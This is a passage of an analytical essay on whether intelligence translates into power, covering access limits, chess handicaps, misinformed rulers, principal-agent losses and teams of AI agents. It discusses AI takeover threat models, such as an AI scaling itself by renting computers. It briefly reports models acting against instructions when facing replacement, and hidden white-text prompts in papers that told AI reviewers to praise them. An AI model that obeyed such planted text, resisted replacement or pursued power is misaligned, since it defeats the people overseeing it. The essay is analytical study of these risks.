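Several readers found this less reassuring than it sounds. A human is weak alone, but one AI system can run as thousands of copies with the same knowledge and perhaps the same goals. Another reader pointed out that AI systems can communicate more easily with one another than with people. If groups are what turn intelligence into power, an AI could become a group by renting more computers. At least at first, it would still need money and someone willing to rent them out.

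### Skill and access

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also object to treating intelligence as one thing, and divide it into capability and power. They say this distinction rebuts the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labor superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system can become more capable without anyone giving it more money, legal rights or machinery. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it. Even if an AI designed a better system, people would still have to decide to install it.

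They write that these limits are external "and should be", so they are partly recommending limits that people would have to maintain. The AI Futures Project doubts that people will. It expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that the companies face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own work. It also thinks arguments over the definition of intelligence don't matter when the gap in ability is large enough. For example, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it is unclear whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

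Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put the difference into a formula. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, gives an AI agent scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), for knowledge relevant to the task (K) and for the actions its permissions and tools allow (C). Luuk calls this last factor control, but "access" is closer to what it means. The agent's impact is

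impact = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

The terms stand for discovering new things, applying existing know-how, and having access to something powerful. An agent with I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2 has an impact of 0.35. Doubling its intelligence (I) raises that to 0.40, while doubling its access (C) raises it to 0.70. Access appears in every term and intelligence in only one, so in this formula access always matters more. Luuk offers the formula as a simple sketch, not a measured law. Its last term does have a basis in reality, since rulers of ordinary ability who inherit a police state can do enormous harm.

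Luuk also simulated agents looking for useful ideas. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas are useful, so its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, making the cleverer agent about 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times. In a digital setting, requiring approvals for key steps cut the cleverer agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because it had been wasting little time and the approvals now took up most of its time.

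These results assume that every test takes the same time however clever the agent is. Good scientists often make progress by finding a quicker test, or by thinking of an idea that was not in the pool. The ceiling of nine also depends on setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1, and Luuk's least intelligent agents fell much further behind. The simulation is more convincing about delay, because an agent that must wait a month for a result or a signature waits a month however fast it thinks. Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker where an agent can test its ideas on a computer. An agent may also use its intelligence to gain access by breaking into other systems.

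### Chimpanzees, cats and emus

People who think intelligence brings power often compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans are physically weaker but decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and the obvious explanation is that humans are cleverer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He cites Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of what human minds make possible, but says that people build such things collectively, using inherited culture and technology.

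David Chapman objects in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, and an increase in innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the Industrial Revolution. Chapman overstates the first point. Long before farming, humans had settled Australia and probably helped wipe out many of its large animals, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is right that intelligence alone did not produce cities or steam engines. Luuk similarly argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the necessary mathematics and measurements.

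How far this lowers the danger from AI depends on how much a new system would have to build for itself. Early humans had to invent writing before they could store what they learned. An AI system does not have to repeat that history because it starts with much of what people have written down, but it lacks the factories and workforce that took people a long time to build.

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the software developer Maciej Cegłowski gives examples of a more intelligent actor failing to control a less intelligent one. He imagines that Stephen Hawking could study cats for years and still be unable to persuade his own cat to get into a carrier. He also cites the "Emu War" of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging crops, but the birds scattered and most escaped.

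The cat example works because Hawking was paralyzed and had to rely on persuasion. Most cat owners use a towel or food, and people decide whether cats breed and where they live. The emus beat a small army unit armed with two machine guns, but in 1934 bounty hunters claimed payment for about 57,000 of them in six months. Both cases show that a much cleverer actor can fail with a bad method or too few tools, but they are poor evidence that it will keep failing when it can try something else.

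The Spanish conquests, which Daniel Kokotajlo uses as precedents for an AI takeover, do not really test whether intelligence makes an actor powerful, because nobody has good reason to think that Cortés or Pizarro was cleverer than the rulers he defeated. Besides their allies and the effects of smallpox, the Spaniards had steel weapons and horses. Pizarro also knew that Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler, while the Inca emperor Atahualpa had no such warning about the Spaniards. Even if a few such advantages can be decisive, the conquests do not show how quickly an intelligent system could obtain them, because the Spaniards brought theirs with them.

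### Chess with a piece missing

Chess is one of the few settings where we can measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources. A program can start without a pawn or a piece, a handicap called odds, and otherwise play a human master on normal terms. Chess ratings are scaled so that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points. The best humans are rated around 2,800 and the best programs, by rough estimates, above 3,500, so without a handicap the programs almost never lose.

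| Year | Program | Grandmaster and rating | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka | Jaan Ehlvest, 2,600 | A pawn | Program won 5.5–2.5 |
| 2008 | Rybka | Roman Dzindzichashvili, 2,550 | A pawn and the first move | 4–4 |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura, 2,790 | Different in each game, such as a pawn or several free moves | Program won 2.5–1.5 |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon, 2,500 | A knight | Human won 5–1 |

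In 2020 a knight looked like too large a handicap for a chess program to give a grandmaster. Since then, the developers of Leela Chess Zero have made versions designed to play with such handicaps. An ordinary program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply with the best ones, which is a poor guide when it is a knight down and every line looks lost. The handicap versions allow for human mistakes, avoid trading pieces and steer toward complicated positions. In fast games, the version without a knight regularly beats grandmasters and the version without a queen beats many strong club players, though people do better with more time to think.

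The programs win these games because their opponents make mistakes. This fits Watts's view that the difference in friction between two sides decides a fight. The size of the handicap that skill can overcome therefore depends on how careful the opponent is, and also on the game. Even the cleverest player can't beat a careful opponent at tic-tac-toe, while the strongest Go programs can give top professionals a start of about two stones.

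Intelligence may achieve less outside chess than in it. Both chess players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practice millions of games before playing one that counts. A political or military planner lacks some of the relevant information and has few chances to practice. But intelligence could also achieve more outside chess, because a chess player cannot make new pieces, move twice in a row or play a thousand boards to win one that matters, while an AI in the world might do something like all of these. Chess also leaves out the authority over other people that Patel considers the main source of power, because the pieces go wherever the player puts them.

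## Why rulers and managers are misinformed

Rulers and managers depend largely on what other people tell them, whereas chess players can see the whole board. A president learns how many tanks the army has, and the head of a retail chain learns what its shops have sold, from reports that subordinates have compiled from other reports. The information can become inaccurate at every step, even when nobody involved is stupid.

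### How a report changes on its way up

Suppose a factory foreman knows that a new machine keeps breaking down, and that his manager chose it. A complaint might make him look incompetent or disloyal, so he reports "some early difficulties". The manager has to defend the purchase, so he tells the director the machine is nearly ready. The director now believes something false, although neither of them told an outright lie.

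Fear makes this worse. The more a dictator frightens people, the more they pretend to support him, and the less he can tell who really does. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Asking people doesn't help, because a disloyal general gives the same answer as a loyal one. Wintrobe thought dictators therefore buy loyalty as well as using force, by overpaying the people they most need. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell explains in a similar way why autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read. Their rulers want to know what the public thinks without the public learning it too.

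Superiors who distrust reports often ask for numbers, but numbers become less reliable once careers depend on them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when patients entered the building. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials partly on economic growth, and the officials have learned to inflate the figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he did not trust the official output figures.

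Even honest reports lose information, because nobody at the top has time to read everything. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought this was the basic flaw in central economic planning. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a worker with an unused skill. Officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices for the information he needs about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economize on it without knowing what caused the shortage.

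The political scientist James C. Scott added that states often remake the world to match their summaries. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he describes German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries who thought of a forest as a quantity of timber. They replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop did well but later ones did badly, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and much of the other life that kept the soil fertile, none of which they had recorded in their tables.

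### The Great Leap Forward

The deadliest example is China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialization and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in 1958. Mao had made caution dangerous by forcing senior colleagues who doubted his targets to confess their mistakes, removing some cautious provincial leaders and promoting enthusiasts.

Local officials then competed to report miraculous harvests, and *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how their claims grew. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, roughly sixty times what Chinese rice farmers average today. All 22 provinces in the data overstated their 1958 grain output, by amounts ranging from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent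 in Shandong. Modest exaggerations can compound into totals like these. If officials at each of five levels had added 15 percent, the figure would have doubled by the time it reached Beijing.

Central leaders began to worry about what to do with all the grain. They moved millions of farm workers into industry and cut the area sown with grain by about 10 percent in 1959. Output was in fact falling steeply, but the state took 10 percent more grain from the countryside that year than the year before, and net grain exports reached a record 4.16 million tons. More than four million people starved to death in 1959 and more than ten million in 1960.

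*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, including one of 30 million. The yearly figures above add up to a total near the bottom of that range. Even the lowest estimate would make this one of the worst famines in history.

Fan and colleagues tested who knew about the famine by comparing decisions made in Beijing with decisions made in the provinces. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to peasants. In 1959, provinces with worse famine were already selling back more, but Beijing did not start to favor the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Deaths then fell to about two million, although the countryside had even less food per person than before. Fan and colleagues infer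 that the provinces knew about the famine and the capital largely did not. Beijing had also cut itself off from other sources of information. It had closed the private grain markets, so no prices rose to signal a shortage. It controlled the press, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

False reports were only one cause of China's Great Famine. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass starvation, so people died because the state left that food unevenly distributed. The government set each region's grain quota in advance, using past harvests, and could not adjust it quickly when a harvest failed. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to this rigidity. Mao had also received some warning. In July 1959 his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a letter criticizing the Great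 Leap Forward, and Mao dismissed Peng.

A sensible superior can correct for flattery. Fan and colleagues discuss an economic model in which workers shade their reports toward what the boss already believes, but the boss expects this and adjusts for it. Mao apparently did not, and the researchers suspect that he wanted to believe the figures. Even if he had assumed that every province exaggerated, he could not have corrected the figures accurately without knowing which provinces had exaggerated by 13 percent and which by 308 percent.

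The famine was so large because officials obeyed. A ruler with the same false beliefs and a weaker state would have seized less grain and killed fewer people. A superintelligence could be dangerous in the same way if it took resources from people it wrongly believed had plenty.

### Putin and Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Adam Elkus's main example, fits the pattern less clearly. Russia's plan assumed that Kyiv would fall within days. Three days before the invasion, Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief on television for stumbling over an answer, which probably discouraged others from bringing him doubts. In March, American officials cited declassified intelligence that his advisers were too frightened to tell him how badly the war was going. Those officials were helping Ukraine and had reason to embarrass Putin, and their claim was more about the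 fighting than the decision to invade.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, sets out a model in which a perfectly rational dictator can end up badly informed. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses aides for their loyalty more than their competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

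Fear can explain only part of Putin's mistake about Ukraine. American analysts could speak much more freely, and many of them also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. They overrated the Russian army and underrated the Ukrainians' will to resist. No document recorded how hard Ukrainians would fight, and many Ukrainians had probably not decided yet. Franker advisers might have persuaded Putin to prepare for a longer war, but they could easily have been wrong about Ukraine too.

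### Reading everything

An AI system that could read every message, ledger and sensor would not need a chain of people to summarize them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy and lets headquarters process far more of that data.

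Retailers moved in this direction long before current AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and managers there came to decide what each store would stock. In *The Skynet That Failed* (2019), Elkus grants that earlier planning tools also made governments measurably more capable, although the tools had serious limits and could be dangerous.

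Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model to show why reading capacity matters. Suppose a company has N similar local managers, and headquarters can handle information from only K of them. Central ownership is then certain to produce more value if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates it with work elsewhere, and α is the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could realize without headquarters. Take 100 managers and an α of 0.5. If headquarters can handle only ten of them, λ has to exceed about 15, which is a lot to ask of coordination. If it can handle all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.5. (Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds, but the formula no longer guarantees it.)

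The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also spread knowledge from the center to the people outside it. Head offices have skills that their branches lack, such as forecasting demand, but a café owner with good AI could do this without belonging to a chain. A ruler's subjects might therefore learn more about him, even as he learns more about them.

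Such a system would have been useful during the Great Leap Forward. Provincial officials had figures for the grain they were selling back to hungry peasants, but the central government did not see them. A reader with access to those figures could have noticed that they were inconsistent with the reports of record harvests.

### What a model leaves out

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are much more doubtful in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the idea of a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some information about something complex and discards the rest. Statistics and prices are coarse-grainings, and so is a language model, which condenses its training text. A government that replaced its officials with a model would exchange one set of omissions for another.

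The details a summary leaves out can also make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar disputes, which will be harder to settle because nobody can say exactly what a language model discards.

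They also point out that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations. A human official who meets an unusual case can use it to rethink the rule, while a model may apply what it learned before with misplaced confidence. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to warn of famines and revolts, which are rare.

Every model leaves things out, but this doesn't tell us how much a superintelligence would miss, since excellent and terrible maps both omit detail. A system that kept the original records could also check them when its summary looked doubtful, which is hard for a minister who has only a two-page briefing.

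Farrell and Shalizi think that people who want to automate government misunderstand what officials do. In the 1930s the US Work Projects Administration had to help unemployed people immediately and also stimulate the economy, and the two aims could call for different projects. The aims can't be measured in a common unit, so somebody has to choose between them, however good the information is. This is a strong argument against the hope that AI could take the politics out of government. It applies less to a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, because such a system would not need to satisfy rival agencies or voters. If its goals conflicted, it could settle the conflict however it liked.

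A model may also misinform its owners when there are things they don't want to hear. Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek's to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Farrell and Shalizi imagine officials asking such a model how national economic strategy applies to ball-bearing factories. It could give a fluent, detailed answer even if no leader had ever considered the question. But if it played down awkward facts, officials would find it harder to see that the strategy was failing. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) had already warned in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make dictators more dangerous in this way. Machine learning, they wrote, might show dictators "a false appearance of consensus" and hide divisions in society until it was too late.

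The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this idea on ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. As Farrell recounts, Yang used a real model from a Chinese social media company that scored posts for political sensitivity. People who fear censorship avoid saying what they think, so the training data for such models contains few examples of the dissent they are meant to catch. Training on more censored posts barely helped, but training on uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

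Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* concludes that changing the algorithms, computing power or amount of data is not enough to solve the problem. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), adds that foreign posts help only partly, because people inside China use coded language that outsiders don't. Platforms still need human censors for ambiguous cases. In 2022, protesters against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text for a filter to match.

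These limits may already be weaker for large language models, because many developers train them on writing from all over the world, including uncensored Chinese text. It is also unclear how much this ignorance harms the government. One reader of Farrell's article objected that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without knowing especially well what people think.

### Lost detail, missing facts and lies

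More reading helps a misinformed ruler most when the facts are on record somewhere but nobody at the top has had time to find them. Farrell and Shalizi accept this, and they think language models could do a remarkable amount of the work of combining scattered records. In their example, paperwork in a Nebraska field office becomes valuable only when someone combines it with statistics from Florida and national data near Washington. Models could also translate between the branches of the American armed forces, whose different terms for the same things cause serious failures of coordination.

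Reading more does not help if nobody wrote the fact down. But the economist Daron Acemoglu goes too far in his 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, when he takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with truly dispersed knowledge. Hayek was writing about statistics, which lump different things together, and a machine can keep every item separate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which only the local shopkeeper might once have known and which sales records now reveal to head office. Cameras and sensors will record many more such facts. Some knowledge will still stay in people's heads, and some does not exist until a person has to make a choice, as when Ukrainians had to decide in 2022 whether to resist the Russian invasion.

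Rare facts are hard to find even in complete records. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people for ten real threats to a regime and judges each person correctly 99 percent of the time. It would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but better accuracy would. At 99.999 percent, the system would flag only about ten innocent people. To reach that accuracy, it would need records with enough information to distinguish a dissident from a harmless grumbler, and people who know that the police are watching will try to keep that information out of them.

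A separate problem is that people write some reports to fool the reader, and they have already begun doing this to machines. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Some of the instructions were in white text on a white background. Farrell and Shalizi expect Chinese officials to do something similar if their superiors start using AI to assess them, since an official can order his staff to write internal documents that make him look good to the model. Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to know whether senior or junior officials would prevail.

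Officials can also interfere with the system itself. During the pandemic, China gave people color-coded health passes on their phones, and a red code could keep them at home. When a banking scandal broke in Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. Anyone who studied the data afterwards would have mistaken these depositors for a cluster of health risks.

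White text is a crude trick that software can catch by comparing a file's contents with what a person sees on the page. A superintelligence should be far harder to fool than a busy official. Someone who invented harvest figures would have to make them agree with freight records, satellite images, food prices and private letters. A superintelligence could also read what people write in secret, so that they wouldn't know to tailor their words to it, although they might guess once it acted on what it had learned.

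Cross-checking fails, however, when one opponent controls all the sources. During the Second World War, British intelligence captured or recruited almost every German spy in Britain and wrote their reports for them. The Germans could compare one agent with another, but the agents agreed because the British directed them all, so reading more reports would only have made the Germans more confident. In 1944 the reports helped persuade German commanders that the main Allied landing would come near Calais, and they kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

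## What happens to orders as they pass down, and what obedient machines change

Even a perfectly informed ruler needs other people to carry out decisions, and those people have their own interests. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to serve the principal's ends, but cannot see everything the agent knows or does. The agent can therefore slack off unobserved (hidden action) or withhold useful facts (hidden information).

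*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine whose owner cannot tell whether the miner is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three; otherwise the find is worth $500. A miner on a fixed wage does not work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000 before wages. If the owner offers a $100 bonus for the better find, the miner works hard and the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus. The bonus works because both of them can see the gold, whereas a president who wants better schools or a general who wants a quiet province has no result that is so easy to measure.

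### An order passing through seven layers

In a large organization the problem repeats at every level. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, worked out how the losses compound. He let α stand for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and assumed it was the same at every level. In a hierarchy with n layers an order passes from one layer to the next n − 1 times, so the share of the top person's intentions that survives to the bottom is

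control = α^(n − 1)

Suppose an organization has a million workers and each superior directs ten people. Above the workers are 100,000 supervisors, then 10,000 managers, and so on up to one person at the top, which makes seven layers. If each layer below the top carries out 90 percent of what the layer above intends, the workers carry out about 53 percent (0.9^6) of what the person at the top intends. Williamson called the missing 47 percent control loss. If each layer carries out 99 percent, the loss is about 6 percent.

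Orders can be distorted on their way down even if nobody disobeys. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, describe the psychological experiments behind Williamson's model. Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl, copied by eighteen people in turn, ended up as a recognizable cat. Williamson thought reports going up and instructions coming down were distorted in the same way. He expected some loss of control even when everyone wanted the same thing, and more when they did not.

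In the model, each added layer reduces the share of the work that the boss controls, but does not limit how much he can get done. With 100,000 workers and six layers, if subordinates carry out 90 percent of each superior's intentions (α = 0.9), the boss gets the equivalent of about 59,000 people doing exactly what he wants. Adding a seventh layer, with ten times as many workers, lowers his control from 59 to 53 percent but raises the equivalent number of fully obedient workers to about 531,000. That number keeps growing with each new layer as long as α times the number of subordinates per superior is more than one. With ten subordinates each, it would stop growing only if at least 90 percent of every superior's intentions were lost.

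Williamson's limit on the size of firms therefore comes from cost. Each extra layer multiplies useful output by nine but the wage bill by ten, so expansion eventually stops being profitable. A dictator who conscripts his workers can keep expanding long after a company would have stopped, and so can an AI system whose additional copies cost it very little. The people behind the lost 47 percent are also still doing something, and some of it may be harmful in ways that nobody ordered.

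Control also depends on how many people each superior can direct. If each could direct a thousand, a million workers would need only three layers, and control at an α of 0.9 would be 81 percent. Human managers who take on that many people have less time for each, which lowers α. A machine that could give its full attention to a thousand subordinates at once would largely avoid this trade-off.

### Whether supervision can stop the losses

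The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz objected in 1978 that the result depends on how superiors supervise. Losses build up from layer to layer if workers know when the boss is watching, because they can slack the rest of the time. Workers who cannot tell have to work properly all the time, and then adding layers need not limit a firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this holds only with bold extra assumptions, and that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White refuted it mathematically.

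Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right, they would have answered only part of Williamson's argument. Surprise inspections deal with laziness, which is a hidden action, but do much less about an honest worker who has misunderstood the order.

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain and that good monitoring can contain them, so firms could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true of a single chain, but organizations can send the same message more than once. Suppose each step delivers an order correctly 90 percent of the time. If three independent messengers carry the order at each step and the recipient believes the majority, each step delivers it correctly 97.2 percent of the time. Over six steps,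 this raises the chance that the order arrives intact from 53 to 84 percent. Computer networks use more efficient versions of this idea to copy files across the world with almost no errors.

Repeating an order does not clarify it if it was ambiguous, and does not make anyone want to obey it. Machines could pass orders down with almost no garbling and still misinterpret them.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They conclude from a computer simulation, in which the quality of communication changes over time, that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They mean that the person at the top no longer has enough information to diagnose what is wrong. The conclusion is hard to use without a time scale, because an organization that stays controllable for a century can do a great deal in that time.

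### A company staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that intelligence alone brings power, but he thinks AI could remove most of these losses inside a company. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines a version of Google run entirely by AI systems as able as its best people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but the imagined company could run as many copies of an AI version of him as its chips allowed. The copies would replace all 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and handling every negotiation according to a single plan.

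Patel's firm would raise α in several ways. The copies would have no careers or interests of their own, so there would be no principal-agent problem among them. They would share the top mind's judgment about what matters. They would pass their internal representations directly to one another instead of putting them into words, and he expects this to eliminate nearly all misunderstanding. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and later absorb what they had learned. If α were 0.99 and each manager could direct a thousand workers, control over a million workers would be 98 percent by Williamson's formula.

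Patel gave only 25 percent odds that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also argues that the copies would worsen the principal-agent problem between owners and management, because shareholders would know as little as they do now while the AI running the company would know everything. In Williamson's terms, the owners are one layer above that AI. If it served half of their intentions, they would have about 49 percent control even with near-perfect obedience below, because the lower layers would carry out a misaligned leader's orders as faithfully as a good leader's.

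He sees a further limit in the market. A giant firm with excellent internal planning could still drift away from what customers want, and its managers could learn this from profits and losses only if the firm still had competitors.

The idea that copies have no separate interests also needs some support. Two copies of a model start out the same, but each then works on its own task and reads different documents. Rauba and colleagues point out that a subordinate AI holds private information if it doesn't pass on what it has read, and that a supervisor may not see its reasoning. They also cite simulated tests in which models facing replacement acted against their instructions. They conclude that designers of AI teams should borrow the remedies economists devised for people, such as better monitoring and rewards that depend on results. They give reasons to expect losses in AI teams but do not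 measure them.

### What happens in teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure them using AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and repairing software, in 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools and instructions, and about the same limit on the total text they could use to think.

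| Structure | How it works | Extra turns | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately and a program joins their results | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with one another | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | One agent assigns and checks the work | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
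| Hybrid | A central agent, plus contact between the others | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The error figures estimate how much extra computation came from failures of coordination, so they do not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compared how many tasks failed, they put the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the debating teams completed slightly more tasks than the single agents. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the structures, error amplification on its own did not predict performance.

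The kind of task mattered far more than the average suggests. On financial analysis, a centralized team scored 81 percent higher than a single agent, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that all of them could already see. The study's most robust finding was that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks.

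These were small teams of 2025 models, and nobody had trained them to work together. The budget was fixed, so every message an agent wrote left less of it for thinking. A fixed budget is a fair way to test whether a team is more efficient than one agent, but a powerful actor can usually buy a bigger budget. People hire a building crew even though it costs more than a single builder, because the crew finishes the house sooner.

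Coordination rules can also make a large difference. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) reports a test in which three AI agents each planned routes for some of the robots sharing a floor. The robots usually collided when each agent improved only its own routes. When the agents also received corrections reflecting their effect on one another, they found collision-free routes in every run and did better than one agent planning for all the robots.

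In an experiment closer to Patel's automated firm, Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, November 2026) trained a model to run small organizations made up of copies of itself. A copy acting as chief executive could hire up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board. All the copies had the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the training rewarded them only for the group's result, so they had no obvious reason to compete. Any copy could also read a colleague's complete record of work.

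The organization scored 39.0 percent on a set of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for the same model working alone. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16, though it did not help with coding. Most of the gain came from doing more thinking, since a single agent allowed to write as much text achieved about four-fifths of it, but took roughly three times as long. The same setup lowered the scores of two models without this training on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, so it seems that models have to learn to work in an organization.

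Coordination still took effort even though the copies had no separate interests. As training went on, they used more computing power to communicate and began to form hierarchies. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as team leaders rose from about 1 to 11 percent. Reviews of colleagues' work also became more common. Patel might answer that these copies had to write messages in words, whereas his would exchange thoughts directly. No one has yet built such a firm, and the evidence so far suggests that identical copies are held back less by conflicting goals but still have to spend time finding out what the others are doing.

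### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a much larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Kim and colleagues had warned that the burden of communication might prevent large teams from working well. They estimated that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to about 157 for a team of ten. Their formula would give 10,000 agents about 21 million turns, or one per agent every two and a half minutes for 88 hours. The formula was fitted to teams of up to four, so it can't be trusted at that size, but it illustrates that the burden of communication can rise steeply and still be manageable.

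Mathematics also suits large teams because success is easy to recognize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Suppose 10,000 agents each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a missing idea. At least one would almost certainly find it, and checking would show which. The others' wasted work wouldn't spoil the result, so a low α would hardly matter.

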